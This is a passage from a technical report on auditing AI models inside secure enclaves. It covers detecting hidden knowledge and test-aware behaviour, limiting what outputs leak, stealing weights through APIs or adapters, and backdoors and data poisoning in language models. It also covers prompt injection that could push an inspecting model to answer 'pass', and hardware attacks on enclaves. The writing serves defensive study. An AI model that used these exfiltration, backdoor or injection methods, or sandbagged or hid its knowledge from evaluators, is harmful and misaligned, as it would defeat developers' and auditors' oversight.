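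| Input gradients | Calculates how small changes to the input would affect the output | Which words trigger a behaviour, and which changes might defeat a safeguard |

Suppose the developer has trained a model to hide what it knows about a dangerous virus. On the contractor's multiple-choice test, the model does no better than chance. The contractor then gives it 500 true and 500 false statements about the virus and records the model's activations for each. The contractor trains a simple classifier on 800 of these recordings to tell true from false, and tests it on the other 200. If the classifier gets 190 right, the model probably still holds the knowledge, and somebody might recover it with a little fine-tuning.

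The contractor would have to rule out simpler explanations, such as the true statements being longer. If the classifier gets only about 100 right, the result is harder to interpret, because the knowledge may be gone or the classifier may be too crude to find it.

Steering can test whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test. The evaluator records activations on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that look like ordinary use, and takes the difference between the two averages. Subtracting this difference from the model's activations as it runs can weaken its recognition of a test. If the model then gives more harmful answers, its earlier score was too favourable. Apollo Research cites the evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview as a case in which testers used steering.

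Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also included fine-tuning among the tests that need deeper access. An evaluator can train the model briefly on related material and see how quickly the dangerous knowledge returns. This is a more direct check than a classifier, but it changes the weights, so the two sides would need a training procedure like the one for the adapter, and the enclave would have to destroy the altered model afterwards.

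Deeper access gives the evaluator far more data about the model. A typical model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers and passes 8,192 numbers from each layer to the next. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up 1.3 megabytes per token, or about 260 megabytes for a 200-token answer, compared with roughly a kilobyte for the answer's text. If the evaluator could record what goes into and comes out of a single weight matrix, a little over 8,000 varied tokens would be enough to calculate the matrix, apart from rounding errors. The enclave should therefore keep the raw recordings, train the classifier itself and release only the classifier's accuracy.

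The system is not fully built. Its designers consider the confidential hardware ready, but the interface still has to be built and tested. They describe three ways to deploy the system, which distribute trust differently so that more developers might agree to take part, and they recommend a small pilot facility as the next step. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain has demonstrated part of the design on GLM-5.1, using vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AISI. That model's weights are public, so the trial resembles the 2024 pilot more than the Gemini test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes the same gap across the field between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has put in place.

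Secret test code is also harder to accommodate when the test examines the model's internals. The three-program layout protects the weights by giving the contractor's code only text. A secret program that analyses activations has to receive data that the developer would never release, and it can encode some of that data in its results. The developer can insist on reading the program, which exposes the contractor's method, or let it stay secret and strictly limit the size of its output.

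## Limiting what the output reveals

MPC and enclaves protect the inputs while a computation runs, but they don't limit what the result reveals. If the agreed program returns the first thousand weights, either method will deliver them. The developer and the contractor must therefore work out how much each output could reveal before they approve it.

### Counting the bits

An egress limit is an enforced restriction on how much data may leave the environment and in what form. The strictest kind fixes the format in advance. An output of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so it can reveal at most n bits of information, even if the code inside is written to leak more. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. The number of correct answers on a thousand-question test has 1,001 possible values, or about ten bits. Rounding the score to a whole percentage leaves 101 values, or just under seven bits.

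The cap applies to each run separately. Hostile code can send the first ten bits of a file in one run and the next ten in another, so k runs capped at n bits each can reveal up to k × n bits.

The adapter in the running example is a far larger output than a score. Suppose it corrects four matrices in each of the model's 80 layers, and each matrix has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. An adapter of rank 16 stores each correction as two thin matrices, one 8,192 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192:

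2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers per correction

262,144 × 4 × 80 = about 84 million numbers

At 16 bits each, they take up 168 megabytes. The table shows how many runs hostile code would need to extract all 140 gigabytes of weights if it could use every bit of the output.

| Output of one run | Most it can carry | Runs needed for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 1.1 trillion |
| Score as a whole percentage | 6.7 bits | 168 billion |
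| Number correct out of 1,000 | 10 bits | 112 billion |
| 1,000 written answers of about a kilobyte each | 1 MB | 140,000 |
| Rank-16 adapter | 168 MB | 834 |

These figures count only the explicit output. A program can also leak information through its running time. If the recipient can distinguish 1,024 possible finishing times, the finishing time can carry ten bits, as much as the score. The length of an answer can leak information in the same way, and an error message can quote the secret. To close these channels, the enclave can pad every output to the same length, release it at a fixed time, and replace all error messages with "failed", which counts as one more possible output value. Every run then takes as long as the slowest one allowed, and an honest contractor gets no error details to help find a bug. Timing is less of a problem in MPC because it performs the same operations whatever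 the inputs.

The limit also needs enforcement outside the agreed program. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported that tests run by an outside firm had reached real companies after a misconfiguration, which shows that agreeing on a boundary does not enforce it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes a control of this kind, which limits how fast data can leave a company's own servers. Because the weights are large, a thief copying them would have to send an unusual amount of traffic for a long time. Anthropic called these controls preliminary when it introduced them in 2025.

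Limiting the size of the output does not protect small secrets, because one bit is enough to reveal whether a patient has a disease. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a large model could help a small one by answering ten yes-or-no questions. On the easier benchmarks, the small model then solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that it had previously failed and the large model could solve. But most of this gain came from the small model checking its own work. On one set of maths problems, it recovered 23 per cent with the large model's answers and 19 per cent when it answered its own questions. The large model was also given the correct solutions. The experiment is therefore only modest evidence that ten bits can transfer much ability.

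### Who receives the adapter

A contractor who receives the adapter could steal the weights by hiding a few lines in the training program that copy them into the adapter file. One run would leak about 0.1 per cent of the model, and 834 runs would leak all of it.

Compression makes the theft faster. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then repaired the damage by training it on a billion tokens. Its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by only 1.6 per cent. Such repairs are practical for a thief but would be impractical for a company that needs to run the compressed model directly. At 1.15 bits per weight, the running example's model would shrink to about 10 gigabytes and fit into 60 adapters. Brown and colleagues suggest that a model of this size might compress to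 0.1 bits per weight, and so fit into six, but for that model they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the repaired model worked.

A limit of one run would still protect most of the weights, but not the developer's source code or training settings, which might fit into a single adapter. Even an adapter that carries no hidden data reveals the number and size of the layers it corrects.

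In the running example, the developer receives the adapter and already has the weights, so the risk is that the adapter could reveal the contractor's secrets, which are much smaller than the weights. A thousand test questions of a kilobyte each would take up less than 1 per cent of the file. Hashing the adapter before decrypting the test set keeps the questions out, but this doesn't protect the training dataset, which the training program has to read. The adapter has room for about 28 million words of plain text, and several times as many with compression, so an egress limit that lets the adapter out may also let out the whole dataset.

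The contractor therefore has to read the training program, including the part that writes the file, and confirm that only the agreed training can change the adapter's numbers. This check rules out deliberate copying, but the agreed training itself also leaves traces of the data.

### What an honest adapter reveals about its data

A model can memorise examples it sees during fine-tuning, but training only a small adapter seems to reduce this. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, generated 1,000 texts from each and searched them for copied or paraphrased passages. When each training example appeared 20 times, more than half of the texts from a fully fine-tuned model contained paraphrases, while the rate for rank-16 adapters stayed close to zero.

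This result is encouraging for the contractor, but the attack was weak. The attacker could only generate text from a neutral starting point, whereas the developer has the adapter file and can prompt the model with the beginning of a particular patient's record. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* also tested one main rank in this comparison, and *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorisation rises with an adapter's rank before levelling off.

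A stronger attacker can test whether a particular record was in the dataset, which is called membership inference. If the dataset contains only patients with one disease, membership reveals the diagnosis. The basic attack measures how well the model predicts the record, because models usually predict their training examples better than other text. Some records are easy for any model to predict, so a better attack checks whether the fine-tuned model predicts the record unusually well compared with the base model.

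In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tried fifteen such attacks on adapters and found that having the base model consistently made them more effective. Against a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on medical exam questions, the best attack scored 0.775, meaning that, given one record from the dataset and one from outside it, the attack would correctly identify which came from the dataset 77.5 per cent of the time. That is far from certainty about any one patient, but the developer in the running example always has the base model and can test as many records as it likes.

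The developer can also learn what kind of data the contractor used without any candidate records. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) started with only the base and fine-tuned weights of a model that sorts news articles. They used gradients, which show how each text would change the weights, to pick suitable documents from a large public collection. A new model trained on these documents reached 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for randomly chosen documents and 88 per cent for the expert benchmark. The method finds public substitutes instead of recovering the private text. An engineering firm whose dataset is valuable because it is unique would therefore lose little, but a firm whose main contribution was choosing the right public documents could lose most of what it was selling.

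### Probabilities and activations

Ordinary APIs provide the clearest example of outputs revealing a commercial model's weights. Before a language model writes a token, it scores every token in its vocabulary. In early 2024, some APIs returned probabilities based on these scores for the five most likely tokens. They also let users add a bias to chosen tokens, for example to make the model follow a required format.

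Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used these two features to recover the last layer of several OpenAI models, with the company's permission. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker sends a prompt and adds a large bias to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside a reference token. The reported probabilities, after subtracting the bias, give the four tokens' scores relative to the reference.
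2. The attacker repeats this until it has a score for every token in the vocabulary.
3. The attacker does the same for thousands of other prompts and looks for a pattern in the lists of scores.

The pattern exists because the last layer computes the scores by multiplying a fairly short list of numbers by a fixed matrix. If that short list had only two numbers, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two columns, however large the vocabulary, and two independent lists of scores would be enough to build all the others. The attacker collects independent lists of scores until any new one can be built from those it already has. The number of lists it needs is the model's width, and together they give the matrix, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

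Recovering the matrix cost $4 for a model called ada and $12 for babbage. Finding the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed the results. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the full matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it. They saw no obvious way to reach deeper layers. In the running example, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last layer would hold just over 1 per cent of the weights.

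OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Even if an API hides the probabilities, an attacker who can set biases can adjust them until a different token comes out on top, and work out the scores from that. The most efficient version of this needed 3.7 queries per score. Removing the biases stops these attacks but also deprives honest customers of a useful feature. A contractor's test rarely needs probabilities or biases, so the enclave can refuse both.

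As in split training, activations can expose the contractor's text to the developer, and so can probabilities. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that two different texts almost never produce the same activations, under conditions that hold for typical language models. They found no match in billions of comparisons on six models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) examines recovery from the last layer of GPT-2, where the remaining difficulty is finding the matching text efficiently.

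*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the full list of output probabilities. The proofs assume exact activations, whereas real machines round them, but the paper also cites earlier attacks that often recover prompts from probabilities in practice. A debugging log with activations or full probabilities should therefore count as a copy of the test questions, and the developer should not receive it even if it contains no text.

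### Narrower outputs and fewer questions

The easiest defence is to release less. If the contractor only needs to know whether a model passes a threshold, the enclave can return one bit, but the contractor then cannot tell a narrow failure from a disastrous one. Rounding scores to whole percentages also removes detail. Both 80.6 and 81.4 become 81, so a small improvement between two versions may disappear.

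An aggregation floor permits the release of a statistic only if it covers at least a set number of records, perhaps 20. This stops anyone from getting an "average" for a single patient, but comparing two permitted answers can still expose one record. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, then 59 when somebody removes one question and reruns the test. The model must have answered the removed question correctly. The floor also hides results for small groups, which is a serious drawback if only four questions concern nerve agents.

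A query budget limits the total number of runs, or of bits released, over the whole relationship. A thousand runs of ten bits each would release at most 1.25 kilobytes. The budget has to cover everyone who might share results, because two contractors with 30 adapters each could together collect the 60 needed for the compressed model. Carlini and colleagues point out that, for public APIs, this means keeping records of all users' queries, which creates its own privacy risk. An evaluator who gets a strange result in the last permitted run cannot follow it up.

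Some tests have to release free text, whose choice of words can encode a hidden message. If the contractor supplied part of the software that runs the model, such as the secret patch in the build example, that software could leak a weight by choosing between two equally natural words according to the weight's next bit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check for this. A model normally picks each token using random numbers generated from a seed. If a trusted program chooses the seed, a second server can process the same text and check whether the model would have picked those tokens with that seed.

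Rounding differences between machines leave a little room for hidden data. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, the check reduced the usable space to less than 0.5 per cent, which would lengthen a one-day theft to more than 200 days. Brown and colleagues give the probability that a theft lasting T days succeeds as (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is a fixed daily chance of detection. If that chance is 1 per cent, the probability of success falls from 99 per cent for a one-day theft to 13 per cent for a 200-day theft. The developer has to run a second, separately secured copy of the model, though checking a finished text is faster than writing it. The check does not help if somebody has trained the model itself to recite secrets.

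Human reviewers can judge things that a bit count doesn't measure, such as whether a harmless-looking table would identify a hospital. But they cannot find a stolen paragraph among 84 million adapter weights or a message hidden in fluent prose. They are also slow, as the 2024 pilot showed. A developer's employee who reviews the contractor's results before release also gets to read them, so the two sides should agree on the format and have software check each result.

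### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much an output can depend on any one record. It does this by adding random noise, and the protection holds whatever else the recipient knows. A program M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values make it stronger. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

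Suppose a hospital's dataset has 40 patients with a rare disease. The developer already knows about 39 of them and suspects that a neighbour is the fortieth. An exact count would reveal whether he is, so the enclave adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, the published count is off by two on average. Any particular count is at most e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely if the neighbour is in the dataset as if he is not. If the developer initially thought the chance was 50 per cent, the published count can raise it to at most 62 per cent.

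Repeated answers weaken the protection because their ε values add up. After ten such counts, ε is 5 and the limit on the developer's confidence rises to 99.3 per cent. To keep the total at 0.5, each count would need an average error of 20, which makes a count of 40 nearly useless but barely affects a count of 40,000. Differential privacy therefore gives the two sides a principled way to limit queries, but the loss of accuracy mainly affects small datasets and rare cases.

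The same idea works for training. At each step, the program limits how far any one record can move the adapter, then adds noise to the combined update. Larger models need more noise in total, so small adapters suit the method. Capano and colleagues used a type of adapter with about 200 times fewer trainable numbers. This lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, a loss they reduced with an optimiser that corrects for the noise. They tested only RoBERTa, a small model, on classification tasks. Ran and colleagues tried four defences on larger models, and differential privacy was one of two that failed to reduce leakage while keeping the adapter useful. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training, and leaving certain layers untrained both succeeded, but neither offers a mathematical guarantee.

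The contractor should check several details before relying on a promised ε:

- If each patient has ten records and the guarantee covers single records, the ε for a whole patient is ten times as large.
- The usual calculation assumes that the program draws every batch at random. Many programs shuffle the data and work through it in order, which is faster. Capano and colleagues cite an analysis in which this shortcut made the guarantee more than four times weaker on one dataset.
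- The developer must not learn the seed that produced the noise.

Differential privacy protects individual records, so it would not hide the general subject of the dataset or stop hostile code from copying weights. If the contractor cannot accept the remaining risk, the adapter can stay encrypted and run only in enclaves that return text, with a limit on the number of queries. The developer could then use the adapter but could not compare its weights with the base model's. The developer would also have to keep paying for protected hardware and could not examine the adapter for hidden behaviour.

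## Checking hidden contributions for sabotage

Attestation shows that the agreed program ran on the committed inputs, but not that those inputs were harmless. In the running example, the contractor's secret patch could open a security hole in the training program, and its dataset could train the adapter to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in its input. The manifests would still be valid, because the enclave would have processed what each side committed to.

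The developer would suffer from such sabotage and would normally look for it by reading the patch and browsing the dataset, but secrecy prevents this. The contractor has a similar problem with the base weights. For example, a hospital that helps fine-tune a model and later uses it cannot tell whether the developer has hidden something in it.

### Compilers that hide their own changes

Even a reviewer who can read all the source code may miss sabotage. Ken Thompson explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, and use the old version to build the new one. Thompson described a compiler with two secret changes. When it compiles the login program, it adds a password that only the attacker knows. When it compiles a compiler, it adds both changes to the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the changes from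 the source code, and later compiled versions will still contain them.

Repeating the build does not expose a sabotaged compiler if everyone uses that compiler, because they all get the same sabotaged program. An attestable build would correctly record the compiler's hash without revealing the sabotage.

The usual reply is diverse double-compiling, which David A. Wheeler published in 2005 and developed in his 2009 doctoral thesis. It uses an unrelated compiler to check a suspect one against its source code:

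1. The checker compiles the suspect's source with the unrelated compiler. This produces a new version of the suspect, with different machine instructions but, if all is well, the same behaviour.
2. The checker uses the new version to compile the same source again.
3. The checker compares the result with the original suspect, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler matches its source, it and the new version follow the same rules, so they compile the source into the same file. If the suspect contains changes missing from its source, the files differ. The method requires a compiler that gives the same output every time, and it fails if the unrelated compiler contains the same sabotage.

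A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source. If the contractor brings its own secret compiler, the enclave could run the three steps on the contractor's source and report to the developer only whether the files matched. If they matched, a reviewer could read the source without worrying that the compiler contains something else.

### Backdoors in the weights

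Weights have no readable source code. For some kinds of model, a trainer can hide a backdoor in the weights that no practical test will find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-out data and finds it accurate. But the company can use a secret key to work out how to change a few details of any application so that the model approves the loan, and it sells this service to applicants.

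The paper defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. As in proofs about encryption, "efficient" excludes algorithms that need an impractical amount of computing time. The paper proves different results depending on what the bank can see.

| | The bank can only query the model | The bank can read the weights |
|---|---|---|
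| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| What the trainer changes | Adds a check for a digital signature in the input | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain problems about lattices, or about patterns hidden in random data, are hard |
| Could someone who sees an altered application learn to alter others? | No | Yes |

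Someone with query access but without the key cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. In the other case, the backdoor stays hidden even if the bank also has the training data and the random numbers. Accuracy tests miss the backdoor in both cases because the altered inputs almost never occur by chance.

The result about random numbers means that an enclave could certify that the agreed program ran on the agreed data, and the model could still have a backdoor if one side had chosen the random numbers. The two sides can prevent this by each committing to a random number beforehand and having the enclave combine them into the seed. The seed is then random as long as at least one side chose its number honestly. This does not help if the trainer also designs the training program or supplies weights from an earlier run, as the developer does here.

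*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the 2022 proof for readable weights does not cover pre-trained models. The proof requires a single layer of weights that follow a known random pattern, and nobody has an exact formula for the pattern that ordinary training produces. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern image networks but states that it lacks a full proof for the same reason.

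*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a deep network can be backdoored so that its weights have almost the same probability distribution as honest weights. Even someone with unlimited computing power could rarely tell the two apart. The proof requires the first layer to consist of fixed random numbers and the later layers to neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The paper also reports a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn found in one of the 2022 designs for readable weights. Someone without the key could efficiently manipulate the model better than the key's owner could. According to the paper, a 2024 method covers language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far from practical.

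These theorems show that a clean result from a detection tool does not guarantee that a model has no backdoor, especially when the supplier of the weights knows which tool the other side will use. They do not show that a backdoor in the running example's model would be undetectable.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without first checking for germs, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, apply the same idea to backdoors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 101 but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs, perhaps including 20 + 30. Instead of asking for that sum directly, the user picks a random number, say 64, and asks for three others:

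20 + 64 = 84

30 − 64 = −34, which counts as 67

84 + 67 = 151, which counts as 50

Each request looks random, so an error planted in the answer to 20 + 30 almost never affects the result. If errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. The user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common answer, which is very likely to be correct.

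The 2024 paper proves that similar methods work on a backdoored model without access to its weights. The proof applies to any model, but only when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear or polynomial function. Good answers in ordinary language have no known pattern of this kind. The paper calls its results preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models, so neither side can rely on it yet.

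### Poisoned datasets

A contractor who supplies only data has less control over the model than one who supplies weights, but may need only a little data to do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. The study was by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and ran each combination three times.

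The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

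Fine-tuning, which is closer to the running example, gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one trained without poisoned examples.

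Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and measure. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex sabotage, such as malicious actions by an AI agent, needs more examples, or whether a backdoor from the initial training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The figure of 250 is therefore evidence that small amounts of bad data can matter, but not a safe limit for any particular job.

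*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives the developer some reassurance about triggers planted only through the labels on training examples. The training process has to learn such a trigger from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. If the trigger's rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights supported this. The attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

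The defender needs examples known to set off the backdoor, though, and the developer normally has none before something goes wrong. The secret dataset contains such examples, but they are not labeled. The proof also does not cover attackers who design the training texts around a secret key, which a contractor supplying the whole dataset could do.

### Reviewers and agreed tests

A reviewer trusted by both sides, as in the two-secret build, is probably the best check on a short patch, but a dataset is often too large to read in full. If 250 of 100,000 records are bad, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has an 8 per cent chance of seeing none of them. If the same 250 are among a million records, the chance is 78 per cent. The reviewer also has to recognise a bad record on sight, and cannot check weights by reading them, however few there are.

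The two sides can also agree that the enclave will release an artifact only if it passes certain tests. Each side should commit to its tests before the job and keep them secret, so that the other cannot prepare an artifact that behaves well only on those tests. These tests can find broken code, a general loss of accuracy or a model that has become more willing to help with dangerous requests.

Testers are unlikely to find a trigger by luck. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, phrases that resembled the trigger usually had no effect, so testers usually couldn't tell when a guess was close. A list of 10,000 words yields a trillion three-word sequences, and trying them all at a thousand prompts per second would take about 32 years.

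A developer who receives the adapter can train it further on trusted data. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German weakened over at least 1,700 additional training steps, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. Further training is a reasonable precaution against bad data, though the changed adapter needs new tests and a new manifest. It works less well against a supplier who sabotages the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a trainer can rebuild any network so that ordinary further training leaves it unchanged, although a network that never responded to training would look suspicious.

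### A language model as the inspector

A language model inside the enclave could read the entire patch and dataset, return a verdict and keep no memory of either. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues call this a Trusted Capable Model Environment in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (2025). The two sides agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs and the permitted outputs. The environment must enforce these limits and erase everything between jobs. The model must also be honest and good enough at the task.

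In one of the paper's examples, an enclave runs secret code, and a public model checks that code against the user's concerns during attestation. The result becomes part of the evidence. In the running example, the model could read the developer's source and the contractor's patch, then output "pass" or "fail" depending on whether the patch opens network connections or weakens a security check. It could also check the developer's hidden code for anything that would copy the dataset into the adapter. Each result would reveal at most one bit about the secret files.

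Shumailov and colleagues call the result a "soft guarantee" because it depends on the model's judgement. In their test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, was right 35 per cent of the time when checking whether a colouring of a network gave connected points different colours. Current models are much more capable, so this score is a poor guide to what an inspector could do today. A more useful finding is that the model was better at writing code to check the colouring than at checking it directly, so an ordinary program should handle any question with a precise answer, such as whether a file appears on a list of approved libraries.

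The proposal also assumes someone has already checked the inspecting model for backdoors, which brings back the original problem. The two sides can reduce the risk by using a public model from a company with no stake in the job, or several models from different companies.

An open-source prototype from 2026 implements the idea on a rented confidential virtual machine. Both sides sign a plan that lists the model, the prompts, any Python code and the permitted output. In the prototype's example, a user submits her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them concerns work. The enclave checks that the company's question fits the plan, sorts the messages and releases only the totals.

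The plan is hard to negotiate because each side must predict how a prompt will work on files it cannot see. A vague prompt about "suspicious" code may flag harmless optimisations, but a saboteur can learn what to avoid from a precise one. The developer and contractor could test draft prompts on mock patches, some with deliberate faults, before agreeing to the plan.

The prototype's design lets the accused side appeal when the model flags something by mistake. That side can make a small correction that removes the flag, or propose another question whose answer would show that the flag was wrong. The model evaluates the appeal inside the enclave. A public log records successful and failed attempts, so repeated attempts to find a version that passes would be visible. If the contractor corrects its patch, the enclave must build the corrected version and put that version's commitment in the manifest.

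The prototype's builders argue that appeals make it safe to use a sensitive inspector that raises many false alarms. This is sensible, but appeals don't help when the inspector misses real sabotage, because nobody then has a reason to appeal.

Prompt injection is a more serious problem. The contractor could hide text in its patch or dataset that instructs the inspector to answer "pass". Limiting the output to one bit protects the secrets, but the contractor needs to change only that bit. Because the model is public, the contractor can also test the injection on its own copy until it works.

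The builders suggest choosing one of several models at random when the job starts, so that an attack has to fool all of them to be sure of success. Each side could also add a filter that looks for injected instructions, and keep it secret so that the other side could not practise against it. These filters would need the same output restrictions as any other hidden code. If the contribution is software, the enclave could delete comments before inspection, which would remove the easiest hiding place.

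The prototype is not ready for real secrets. Anyone can sign in to the demonstration as either side and see the other's data, and a restart may erase the plans and files. No hostile user has yet made a serious attempt to break it. Neither its builders nor Shumailov and colleagues measured how often a model finds sabotage planted in code or data, so an inspector's "pass" should supplement the other checks.

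### Matching the certified artifact to the one in use

Even if an artifact passes every check, the developer could deploy a different one. The record would still be valid, but it would describe a file that nobody uses. With ordinary software, customers can detect this by comparing the program's hash with the one in the certificate. People who use a model over the internet can't do this because they never receive the weights.

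They would need evidence from the machine that answers them. In the audit protocol described earlier, an enclave signs each answer together with the model's hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a way to do this with less overhead. The enclave hashes the weights once at startup and creates a signing key, which the hardware attests once. The enclave then uses the key to sign a record for every answer, covering the weights, any adapter, the user's input, the output and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). The record must include the system prompt because changing it can alter a model's behaviour without changing the weights.

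Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a backdoor could serve as proof of who trained a model. The trainer would reveal a secret input that produces an otherwise impossible match between two outputs, and anyone could check this with two queries. But the match depends on the fixed first layer, so it could survive changes to the later layers and would not show that the model is the certified version.

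Proving that no other artifact exists is harder, because attestation covers only what runs inside a particular enclave. The contractor can release its key only once, which prevents anyone from training a second adapter on its dataset unless the data leaks. But the developer has its own weights and can train other adapters elsewhere with other data, and a signature on the certified adapter would not reveal them.

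The developer could restrict its serving system to artifacts that have a manifest in a public log, and use attestation to prove that the system enforces this rule. A secret adapter could still exist, but that system would not run it. Somebody would then have to confirm that the developer has no other serving system. The prototype's builders propose that an evaluator with access to the whole company do this, and return periodically to check that the approved system still handles the real traffic.

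## Attacks on enclave hardware and software

Every procedure for building, training or testing in an enclave assumes that the enclave is secure, but researchers have found ways to break nearly all the server enclaves on sale. Some attacks require physical access to the machine, some require control of the host's software, and others exploit a mistake in the program inside the enclave.

The attacks also differ in what the victim loses. Attacks on secrecy let the attacker read the weights or the test questions, while attacks on integrity let the attacker change data, perhaps including a test score. Losing an attestation key can be worse than either, because the thief can then sign a report for an enclave that doesn't exist. In the running example, the developer's key service would accept such a report and send an ordinary computer the key to the weights.

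### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. It uses an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the data passing through. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *Poster* that they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker must also control the machine's operating system, which a dishonest host already does.

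The interposer captures only encrypted data, but Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address always gives the same encrypted block. For example, a program might write patients' results, each either "positive" or "negative", one after another to a single address. An observer would see only two different blocks and could tell which patients have the same result. An observer who already knew one patient's result could work out all the others.

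This trick reveals little about data that is hard to guess, such as model weights. A 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, which have too many possible combinations to list. Cryptographic keys are more exposed because signing software looks up values in a small table, and the private key determines which ones. Chuang and colleagues recognised these values by their encrypted form and recovered an Intel key from a single signature.

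Mixing a fresh number into every write would hide the repetition. Intel's early SGX processors for personal computers had stronger protection of this kind, but only for up to 512 megabytes of memory. Intel dropped that protection in its server processors so that they could protect up to a terabyte of memory. It has told the researchers that no microcode update can change the encryption in existing processors.

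The researchers stole the machine-specific key that certifies attestation keys from a fifth-generation Xeon server that was fully up to date by Intel's own checks. With it, they could create their own attestation keys and sign reports for any SGX or TDX software. Intel's advisory, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected.

On AMD's Zen 5 servers, the researchers extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. This breached the virtual machine's secrecy but did not expose AMD's attestation key. The servers' Ciphertext Hiding feature stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it does not stop a device attached to the memory itself.

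TEE.fail also defeated Nvidia's check without breaking a GPU. The processor's report ties a GPU's report to one machine, so once the researchers could forge it, they presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX, then passed the check while running with no protection. One of them was a front end for a language model. In the running example, a host that did this could read all 140 gigabytes of weights from ordinary memory while both parties saw valid reports.

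### Older and newer memory devices

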